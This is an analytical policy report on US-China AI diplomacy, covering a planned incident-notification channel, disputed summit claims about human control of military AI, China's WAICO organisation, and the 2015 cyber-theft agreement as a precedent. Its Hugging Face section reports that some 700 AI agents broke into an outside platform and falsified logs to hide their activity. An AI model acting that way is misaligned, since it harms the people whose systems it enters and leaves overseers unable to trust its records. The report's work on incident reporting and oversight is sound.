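The two governments' accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The State Council wrote "AI" throughout the passage. The difference hardly matters while both names cover the same technology, but officials deciding which events to report will need one definition. In ordinary technical usage, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, and no such system has yet caused an incident.

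Neither passage limits what either country may build, sets a capability threshold above which special rules apply, or provides for inspection. The two governments also left open what counts as an incident and when the channel has to be working. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the summit's working groups, including faster work on military crisis communications.

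### How the incident channel would work

A hotline is easy to install, but it is harder to ensure that the person who answers it has useful information, which depends on companies. OpenAI or Moonshot AI would learn of a runaway agent before any ministry did, so companies would need a duty to report such incidents to their own governments, as Paul Triolo described to VOA. Such a rule would need a deadline and a named agency to receive the reports. It would also need penalties, because a company that has lost control of its own system has a strong incentive to keep quiet while it investigates.

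Triolo suggests that a likely trigger for notifying the other government would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages, and officials would be more likely to take each one seriously. But harm often shows up late, and a warning is most useful before it occurs.

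Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel suits accidents better, because a government gains by quickly explaining a mistake made in one of its laboratories. It won't report a hack it ordered, and might even use the channel to pass the hack off as a malfunction. Sisson adds that both leaders should hear quickly of any incident involving nuclear command systems, so the channel would need a way to alert them as well as technical staff of its own.

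Triolo would place those staff in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. They would have to know each other's formats and contacts in advance, and ideally practise with invented incidents. He also thinks the channel's survival in a crisis depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning describes how an agent got in, which may reveal an unrepaired security flaw that either country's hackers could exploit. The first message could instead describe how to recognise and stop the agents, and leave out the flaw until the affected companies had fixed it.

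### The Hugging Face attack as a test

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months before the two governments agreed on a channel, but the timeline shows how such a channel could have been useful. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and coverage in Fortune. Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide their activity, VOA reports.

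If American law had required companies to report within 24 hours, OpenAI would have had to notify the responsible agency by 21 July, because it knew on 20 July that it had something to report. The agency would then have checked the case against the threshold. The case would probably have failed Chan's test, because the agents did little damage, but it would have met Triolo's, because they broke into an American platform. Under Triolo's test, if American staff had taken another day to confirm the facts, they would have called their Chinese counterparts on 22 July, eleven days after the attack began.

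That delay wouldn't have harmed China when the target was an American company. But if the same agents had got into a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from American servers, along with false logs, and nobody in Washington could have told them it was an accident until 20 July. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that rivals who distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A phone line alone wouldn't have shortened those nine days, because most of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its own agents had done.

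The channel would therefore work better if the two governments used it to ask questions as well as to give warnings. Beijing could have called on 12 July to ask whether the intruders were American, and Washington could have asked its few frontier companies to check their running agents that day. OpenAI might then have found the swarm a week earlier. This would require a government that can demand prompt answers from companies, and companies that keep good enough records to provide them.

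The Chinese developer Moonshot AI could report what its agents do on its own servers, but it publishes its models' weights and can't see how other people use them. If someone in a third country ran a swarm of agents on Kimi K3, the company might learn of it from the news. A reporting duty would therefore have to cover the data centres and cloud companies that run large numbers of agents, as well as developers. A bilateral arrangement would also leave out other affected countries. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and a channel between the US and China would not have helped it.

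### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what he wanted from the next meeting. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He presented the talks as a way to prevent misunderstandings and warned his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences. The testing exchange was the most concrete addition since September and, if it happened, would move the dialogue from general talk about risks to the companies' work.

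Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, with He Lifeng attending. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In the agency's longer Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Trump named superintelligence, after agriculture and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Neither account mentions testing, the incident channel or a session of the AI dialogue.

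The next day, Bessent claimed much more, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later in the interview spoke of launching a "major military operation".

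These formulations differ greatly. A missile-defence system that automatically fires at incoming rockets makes a military decision with no human involved at that moment. The first version would seem to forbid this, while the others would allow it unless someone called the firing a major action. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved but may not be in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions must stay human. He told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. Accepting a strict rule would mean giving up some of that speed.

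Xi's sentence in the Chinese readout is compatible with Bessent's claim but doesn't confirm it. Xi was talking about AI in general and saying what the two countries should do. Xinhua reported this as his position, whereas it listed the action plan as agreed. VOA found no written statement from the talks that mentions the military understanding, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent may well be accurately describing what the presidents said to each other, but the narrower nuclear commitment of 2024 is firmer because both governments published it.

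The treasury secretary was also an odd source for the news. The two defence departments had held a crisis-communication meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and Chinese and American officers were meeting in Shanghai during the summit. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes discussions of air and sea encounters and how to avoid miscalculation. Those officers, or their superiors, would have to turn a promise about military AI into orders, but nobody has announced that they are working on such a promise.

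At the White House that day, Trump said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", because superintelligence "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September, he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He didn't say what the joint guardrails would cover or when negotiations would take place, and the Chinese readout mentions no guardrails or anything similar.

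### A missing session and a meeting in Miami

Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and VOA had expected a round of talks during or around the APEC summit. By early December, neither side appears to have announced that one had taken place. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. If no exchange took place, the governments missed the only deadline in the September texts.

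Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne lists the remaining business for that meeting as tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and the fate of the trade truce. It mentions no AI agreement. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". The presidents could still use the meeting to name contact points for the incident channel or publish the military understanding, neither of which needs long negotiation. The action plan from Shenzhen might also cover AI, but Beijing has given no details or timetable.

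### A first step, or something to do instead

Several specialists see these talks as a beginning. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, who doubts that the relationship can support much more, said in a Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion that dialogue could still build confidence and help each government understand the dangers. In China Daily, a commentator named Teng recalls that Washington and Moscow cooperated to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely. He would limit cooperation, which he calls "responsible self-protection", to shared risks such as AI-enabled cybercrime, crisis communication and model testing. On this view, officials who have handled a few incidents together will know whom to call and have some idea of whether the other side tells the truth, both of which they would need before agreeing on anything more demanding.

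Others think that Beijing's goal is to prolong the talks. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that the year's summits achieved Xi's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that China gained strategic space and the United States gained nothing. Both were judging the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan, so this is only indirect evidence about AI. But the argument is easy to apply to AI, since a government in a dialogue on AI risk can answer every call for restraint by pointing to the next meeting while its laboratories carry on as before.

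The same suspicion applies to Washington. VOA reports that Trump said at the APEC summit that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. A day or two later, he announced joint guardrails with Xi. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead because he considers it the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, concludes that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. That is a fair description, and it's close to what Amodei proposes.

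The talks so far fit both readings, because neither government has been asked to give up anything it wants. They are reasonably good evidence that China would share some incident reports and perhaps testing methods, which would protect its own networks, but much weaker evidence about whether it would slow down. In more than two years, nobody has publicly reported either delegation proposing a limit on the pace of development, so Beijing hasn't had to accept or refuse one in the talks.

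China's conduct on nuclear weapons suggests how it might respond. In Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Yet Global Times rejected three-way arms negotiations as neither fair nor realistic, because China's arsenal is far smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. China would probably reason the same way about AI models, and accept rules against accidents well before it accepted a limit that kept it behind the United States.

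Even rules against accidents require the two sides to keep talking, and Beijing has repeatedly suspended talks over Taiwan, as it did in July 2024. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, China also suspended military maritime safety talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until April 2024. Those talks are meant to prevent collisions between ships and aircraft, which endanger Chinese crews as much as American ones, yet they stopped for 20 months. They continued through the July 2024 dispute, however, so Beijing doesn't suspend all talks in every dispute.

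An incident channel is more like the maritime talks than arms control talks, so it is more likely to survive. But it would be most useful during a Taiwan crisis, when each side would be quickest to mistake an accident for an attack. China has also been most likely to stop answering during such crises. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that technical staff will keep exchanging warnings even if ministers suspend the dialogue, but the September texts include no such agreement.

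## The international cooperation China proposes

China has spent three years promoting its own programme for international cooperation on AI, separate from its talks with the United States. The programme is open to every country, and its main aim is to spread the technology more widely. Chinese officials also say that AI must stay under human control, but in their main proposals they don't ask anyone to develop it more slowly.

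### The Initiative and the Action Plan

Xi Jinping announced the first proposal in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by the foreign ministry, suggests that governments test AI systems and manage them according to their risk, and that developers ensure AI "always remains under human control". Under the proposal, every country, whatever its size or social system, would have an equal right to develop and use AI. Beijing also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold other countries back, terms it usually uses for American export controls.

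The Initiative's rule that AI must stay under human control could be a red line, but Beijing didn't define control, name any capability that developers must not build, or mention the training of frontier models. The rest of the Initiative consists of proposals for talks and a tentative interest in testing. China's UN ambassador forwarded the text to the Secretary-General in a letter dated 23 October 2023, which put it on the record but didn't oblige China or anyone else to act.

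The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* is more practical. The foreign ministry published it in July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. Under it, countries would build a system of risk tests, share information about AI safety threats and develop emergency responses. Another point suggests platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. These ideas reach the levels of incident notification and shared testing methods, and they overlap with what Washington later agreed to discuss. Mutual recognition would require testers to trust each other's methods, but it could spare Chinese companies a second round of tests abroad.

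The Action Plan is also voluntary, and much of it would speed up AI development. In it, Beijing encourages "bold experimentation", more data centres and the removal of "technology barriers". Its priorities had changed little a year later. A plan that Chinese ministries issued in July 2026 includes better access to data and computing power and more open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* describes a separate plan on ethics that calls for cooperation on managing risks.

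China's support for open-source AI would make a pause harder to enforce, since nobody can recall a published model. Beijing has good reasons to favour open models, which poorer countries can run without an American supplier's permission. But it hasn't explained how it would limit dangerous capabilities while supporting open models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 Beijing also proposed a permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, among them Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, as the foreign ministry reports in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*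 (2026). By mid-August, 38 countries had signed.

China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it. The agreement needs only three ratifications to come into force. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says it came into force on 26 November, but the site gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two. Members have already met in Beijing for what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit.

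The most detailed account of the agreement comes from Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist who sits on an expert council for the BRICS group of emerging economies. In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the newspaper Kommersant, she writes that each member has one vote on a governing council and pays annual dues. The organisation covers only civilian AI. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. According to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI products work together and support open source.

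WAICO is the only Chinese proposal that is a treaty, so it binds its members. But the duties Sytnik describes concern running the organisation. She mentions no limit on training, no requirement to report incidents and no power to inspect laboratories. Safety is among WAICO's stated aims, and members could one day agree on standards for testing models, but for now it belongs at the lowest level of commitment, as a discussion forum with a permanent staff.

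WAICO would also be a poor place to negotiate a slowdown. No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed, so China is the only member with companies near the frontier. If WAICO limited frontier training, the limit would in practice restrict only China, so Beijing has no reason to propose one unless the United States joins. In a People's Daily article before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az, citing a Brussels publication, reports that Beijing made the same offer to the European Commission.

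### A leading role for the United Nations

China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. That is in tension with the Initiative, in which China supported talks on an AI institution within the UN framework, and with the Action Plan, in which it called the UN "the main channel". Chinese officials answer that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Sytnik's defence is more practical, arguing that the UN gives 193 countries a place to agree on principles but doesn't provide chips, cloud computing or rights to use models.

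China supports the UN's two AI bodies, whose terms the General Assembly set in resolution 79/325 of August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists who assess the evidence on civilian AI without prescribing policy, and the other is a regular meeting of governments. Neither can restrict an AI laboratory. In February 2026, China was among the 117 countries that voted in favour of the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

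China risks little by asking the UN to lead on AI, because General Assembly resolutions don't bind governments and China could veto a binding decision in the Security Council. Still, China has been more willing than the United States to let an international body examine the risks of AI.

### Declarations signed and declined

China has also responded to texts that other countries wrote. In November 2023, at a British summit, it signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, 26 other countries and the EU. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including through a loss of control. They promised to cooperate on understanding the danger by talking and supporting research, but the declaration set no limit on what anyone could build.

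| Declaration | Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI | Signed | Signed |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI | Did not sign | Wrote it |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier AI risks | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Frontier AI risks | Did not sign | Signed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI | Did not sign | Signed |
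| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Military AI | Did not sign | Did not sign |

None of these texts is legally binding. For frontier AI, the most important one China declined to sign is the ministerial statement of May 2024, whose signatories agreed to work on thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe. A pause or an enforced red line would first need such a threshold. China did sign the Paris statement, which said little about catastrophic risks and so committed China to less.

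China's refusal to endorse an international document doesn't always mean that it objects to the content. The September 2024 blueprint on military AI called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Beijing didn't endorse it, yet two months later Xi affirmed nearly the same principle with Biden in Lima. The blueprint covered much else, so Beijing may have objected to another part. But it may also find it easier to make a promise directly to Washington, as an equal, than at a summit that American allies organise.

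At the 2026 round in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the two largest military powers, the United States and China, did not. A separate negotiation in Geneva on autonomous weapons went further that September, when 128 countries agreed on a non-binding framework, according to the OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026). China and the United States both belong to the convention that hosts those talks, which work by consensus, so neither can have blocked the text. Human rights groups complained that it weakened protections for civilians. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI reports that in 2025 the negotiators were still discussing what to call an autonomous weapon and what "context-appropriate human control and judgment" should mean. If two governments promised human control of AI in general, they would have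 to settle the same questions.

### What Chinese scientists have asked for

Some Chinese scientists have asked for much more than their government has. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI. They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. The Chinese signatories included Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua University. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, also signed.

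Later meetings dealt with how to make such limits work. In Venice in September 2024, participants wanted governments to require developers to register advanced models and to set "tripwires", warning signs that would trigger action. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that others could verify. The Beijing rule on self-improvement is close to the speed limit that Amodei proposed two and a half years later, so the idea already had prominent supporters in China.

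Yao and Zhang also signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would pause work on one kind of system, and goes well beyond what Amodei asks for.

All of them signed as individuals, and neither government adopted the texts. Xue has led an official expert committee on AI governance and advises the State Council, so he can make the argument to policymakers, but his signature doesn't commit them. Beijing allowed prominent professors at a state university to publicly call for a ban, which suggests it doesn't regard the subject as forbidden. Chinese negotiators could also cite these professors' arguments if they ever want to.

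### Equal access or influence

Beijing says it wants poorer countries to share in AI and have a say in its rules, and its offers fit that account. At the July conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and Beijing will give 30 countries a weather-warning system. He said AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" rather than one country's "solo performance", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. China has one vote in WAICO, as do Togo and Laos, and could be outvoted because two-thirds of those voting can decide if consensus fails.

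Critics think Beijing uses these open forums to gain influence and turn other countries against American controls. In the same week, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept". The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* calls this a clear rebuke of American policy and argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without having authority. A country that adopts Chinese technical standards, trains its engineers in China and builds on Chinese models will probably keep buying from Chinese companies.

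WAICO's rules leave room for China to have a large influence over it. According to Sytnik, the agreement sets no maximum on one donor's share of the budget, doesn't require a public record of donations, and creates no independent scientific body. The secretariat will work in Shanghai, and whoever drafts a standard usually has more influence than a country that only votes on it. Sytnik sees the organisation as a continuation of China's long campaign to promote its own standards. Her criticism is worth taking seriously because she writes for a Russian audience and thinks Russia could benefit from membership.

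The council could also begin with very few members. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that if only three countries had ratified, two would make a quorum, and a single vote in favour could carry a decision if the other country present abstained. More ratifications will remove the problem. If all 38 signatories ratify, 26 will make a quorum and 18 votes could be enough.

Washington has similar ambitions. Bessent said in May that the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world", as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports. According to Sytnik, American officials have drafted a warning that countries that join a rival Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group.

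The two motives are compatible, because a government that sincerely thinks everyone deserves access to AI would also oppose rules that deny it chips. Chinese complaints about export controls are therefore not evidence for one motive over the other. Neither motive gives Beijing a reason to slow down, since under both it wants more countries to use more AI and prefers that the AI be Chinese.

China's actions when openness goes against its interests will be better evidence of its aims. If it mainly wants influence, Chinese money and staff will probably dominate the secretariat, members will adopt standards that suit Chinese companies, and the council will spend much of its time condemning American controls. If access and a fair say matter more to China, it should accept an occasional defeat in the council, publish who pays for what, and let other members' experts test Chinese models and report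 their findings.

Kazakhstan could be an early test, because it joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. China would strengthen its case by giving Kazakhstan the same training and technology as other WAICO members while Kazakhstan keeps its American ties. If Beijing made that help depend on leaving Pax Silica, it would be forming the kind of exclusive group that it told other countries in 2023 to avoid.

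## The 2015 agreement against commercial cyber theft

In September 2015, Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama agreed at the White House that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking. Beijing's own international proposals would require little sacrifice from anyone, but this agreement committed China to ending a practice it had always denied. It is the closest precedent for a Chinese promise of restraint on AI because it was voluntary, covered secret work on computers, and did not provide for inspectors.

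### What the two presidents agreed

Morrison (2019), in *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, a memorandum for the US Senate, lists the agreement's terms. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets and similar business data by hacking intended to give companies or whole industries a competitive edge. The two governments would answer each other's requests for help against malicious hacking, hold a high-level dialogue twice a year, and set up a hotline. They also agreed to cooperate on investigations and electronic evidence, according to the extract from the White House fact sheet in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*.

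Whether a theft breaches the agreement depends on its intent. A Chinese hacker could still copy the plans of an American fighter jet for China's air force, but not to help a Chinese manufacturer sell airliners. The agreement did not cover spying on governments and armies, or preparing to disrupt another country's power or water supply. Such preparation became a larger American complaint after 2020.

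This line suited Washington because, by Obama's account, it gave up nothing. He said that the US government doesn't spy for commercial gain, according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). He also said Xi had told him that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of every person in a country of 1.3 billion. Obama accepted that, but expected Xi to show that the state wasn't sponsoring the thefts. Because of the word "knowingly", Beijing could still say that any hackers the Americans caught were acting on their own.

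### The pressure before the deal

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant, later part of FireEye, accused a Chinese army unit of hacking 141 firms in 20 industries since 2006. A few months later, Edward Snowden's leaks made it easy for Beijing to answer such accusations by pointing to American surveillance. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking five American companies and a labour union, the first time it had charged foreign state employees with commercial hacking.

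The officers were unlikely to stand trial, but sanctions could hurt Chinese companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let his government freeze the property of hackers and those who worked with them, and by the end of August the press was reporting that his government was preparing sanctions on Chinese firms. On 16 September he called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Analysts thought Xi would cancel his September state visit if the sanctions came just before it. Morrison writes that the threat of sanctions appears to have prompted Beijing to send a senior delegation to Washington that month for four days of talks. The presidents announced the agreement about two weeks later.

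Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place after Xi agreed to the deal. He said he would watch whether actions followed the words, and that he could impose sanctions for past thefts as well as new ones.

### Counting the intrusions

The most detailed public evidence on compliance is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). Using its investigations for clients and its monitoring of their networks, FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, from early 2013 to mid-2016. It counted a compromise whenever a group got into a network from outside, and found 262, of which 182 were at American organisations. Activity began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It dropped again just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity during the meeting.

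FireEye's monthly count fell from more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye's chart shows the compromises active in each month, so one that lasted several months was presumably counted in each of them. If each compromise were counted only once, April 2014 alone would account for more than a quarter of the total.

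These figures are least reliable for the months after the agreement. Victims often discover a break-in long after it happens, and the blogger emptywheel pointed out that FireEye's numbers might rise as companies called it in to deal with older hacks. Companies had two years to discover break-ins from 2014 but only a few months to discover those from early 2016. The count also covers every kind of intrusion, including spying that the agreement allowed, so a 90 percent fall in hacking doesn't mean a 90 percent fall in commercial theft. On the other hand, FireEye sells protection against hackers and had little to gain from reporting fewer intrusions.

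Chinese groups continued to break into companies. In April and May 2016 three of them entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye saw no data leave. Another group had packaged files on navigation projects at an American software company in 2014, probably to steal them. It came back in early 2016 and looked at files on the same project but didn't take any. That could be a sign of restraint, or the hackers may have found nothing new. Even if they had taken the files, it would have been hard to tell whether the theft was commercial. Navigation technology also has military uses, and FireEye says it can't classify such cases without knowing how the thief uses the data.

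Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its pledge. But a senior US official said the administration wasn't ready to declare full compliance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. In August 2018 Michael Moss, a US intelligence official, said that Chinese hacking continued at volumes "significantly lower" than before the agreement. Two months later the security company CrowdStrike called China the most prolific state hacker in the first half of that year. Both statements can be true, and the US government has published no statistics showing how much of the remaining activity was commercial theft.

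### Why the hacking fell

The decline in hacking began a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it, though it may have helped to keep hacking low afterwards. The threat of sanctions also came too late to start the decline, because Obama didn't issue his order until April 2015. The threat is a better explanation for Beijing's decision to sign than for the fall in hacking.

The indictment of the five officers fits the timing much better, since the decline began within weeks or months of it. But after taking power in late 2012, Xi had also begun a campaign against corruption, whose targets included officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own purposes. In February 2014 he took charge of a new leadership group on internet security. If some of the hacking was freelance work by people on the state payroll, he had reason to stop it whatever Washington did.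 He didn't reorganise the army's cyber forces until 31 December 2015, which was too late to have started the decline but may have made it last.

FireEye attributes the change to a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reports that American intelligence officials largely agreed that the change was part of a wider effort by Xi. If they were right, Xi was already partly doing what he promised Obama, for his own reasons.

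The hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye found no coordinated change in their methods, although one group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them. Some hackers got in through managed service providers, companies that store and process data for other firms. Breaking into one provider can give hackers access to many clients' networks, and those clients may see only what looks like their usual contractor at work. Better concealment probably explains some of the fall in FireEye's count, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because American intelligence agencies have their own sources and still saw much less hacking in 2018.

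### The accusations of 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the office that runs American trade policy, accused China of conducting and supporting thefts from American companies' networks. This was one finding of its Section 301 investigation into unfair trade practices, which led to tariffs. Inside U.S. Trade's *State Department 'monitoring China's adherence' to 2015 agreement on espionage* reports that the trade office claimed China had violated the agreement, while the State Department would say only that it was monitoring compliance. The State Department's reluctance is a reason to treat the claim with some care, since the trade office was making a case for tariffs at the time.

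That December, the Justice Department charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, as members of a hacking group known as APT10. The department said they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, and that the group was active from about 2006 to 2018. Prosecutors said the hackers breached more than 45 organisations in 12 American states, according to Fox Business' *China calls US arrogant and selfish after hacking indictment*. SecurityWeek reports that Britain accused China of breaking a similar promise made to London in 2015.

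Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the alleged hacking violated the 2015 commitment. The victims included mining, packaging and consulting companies, which are hard to describe as military targets. But the two men charged were out of reach of American courts, so prosecutors have not had to prove the allegations at trial.

Hua Chunying of China's foreign ministry replied that the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets "in any way". According to China Daily, she added that it was an open secret that the United States spied on foreign governments, companies and individuals on a large scale. Her denial also covers the years before 2015, when the evidence against the Chinese army was strong, so it is of little help in judging whether anything changed after the agreement.

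### A trade war or a false promise

One explanation for the renewed theft is that the trade war removed China's reason to hold back. The trade office said in November 2018 that thefts had grown in "frequency and sophistication" since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. The two governments had held three rounds of talks under the agreement by the end of 2016 and a fourth in October 2017, and Morrison thinks the trade dispute may have led to the talks' suspension. Obama had offered Beijing a way to avoid punishment, but once Chinese exporters faced tariffs anyway, the government had less to lose by letting its hackers resume. The trade war can't fully explain the theft, though, because the trade office was already alleging theft before the tariffs began, and APT10 had supposedly been active throughout.

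Another possibility is that Beijing never meant to keep its word. Rosenstein said only that the evidence suggested China might not intend to honour its promises. He said many of the alleged targets belonged to the industries in "Made in China 2025", a plan to lead in ten fields of advanced manufacturing. That gives Beijing a continuing motive for theft after 2015. But this view doesn't easily explain why Moss still reported a much lower volume of hacking nearly three years after the promise. Xi's domestic reforms might explain the drop, but then at least some of the restraint was real.

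China more likely complied in part at first and then complied less. The 2014 charges named army officers, while the 2018 case concerned the Ministry of State Security, so the army may have reduced its spying while the intelligence service continued. This is only suggestive, because prosecutors choose their cases. An analyst in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* says that the use of contractors makes it difficult to tell what the state has ordered, and that many large Japanese and South Korean companies make military products too. Beijing could regard spying on those companies as permitted even when its own companies benefited.

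### What the agreement suggests about AI

In 2015 China agreed to give up hacking for commercial theft, but kept the uses of hacking its army and intelligence services needed most. A red line against AI help with biological weapons would require a similarly limited concession. Pacing or a pause would affect work on frontier models for every purpose, including military ones.

American pressure worked best when China could avoid the punishment by changing its behaviour. Salib's proposed trade threats would meet that condition, but Amodei's chip restrictions would not. Hacking fell before 2015, which also suggests that what China does before it signs anything is worth watching. Beijing would accept a limit on AI much more easily if its regulators had already begun to impose it at home.

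An AI agreement could easily have the same problem of judging intent. Under a limit on recursive self-improvement, inspectors might have to decide whether a model writing code was working on an ordinary product or on its own successor. Negotiators could avoid some of these arguments by limiting something measurable, such as the compute used in a training run, instead of the purpose of the work.

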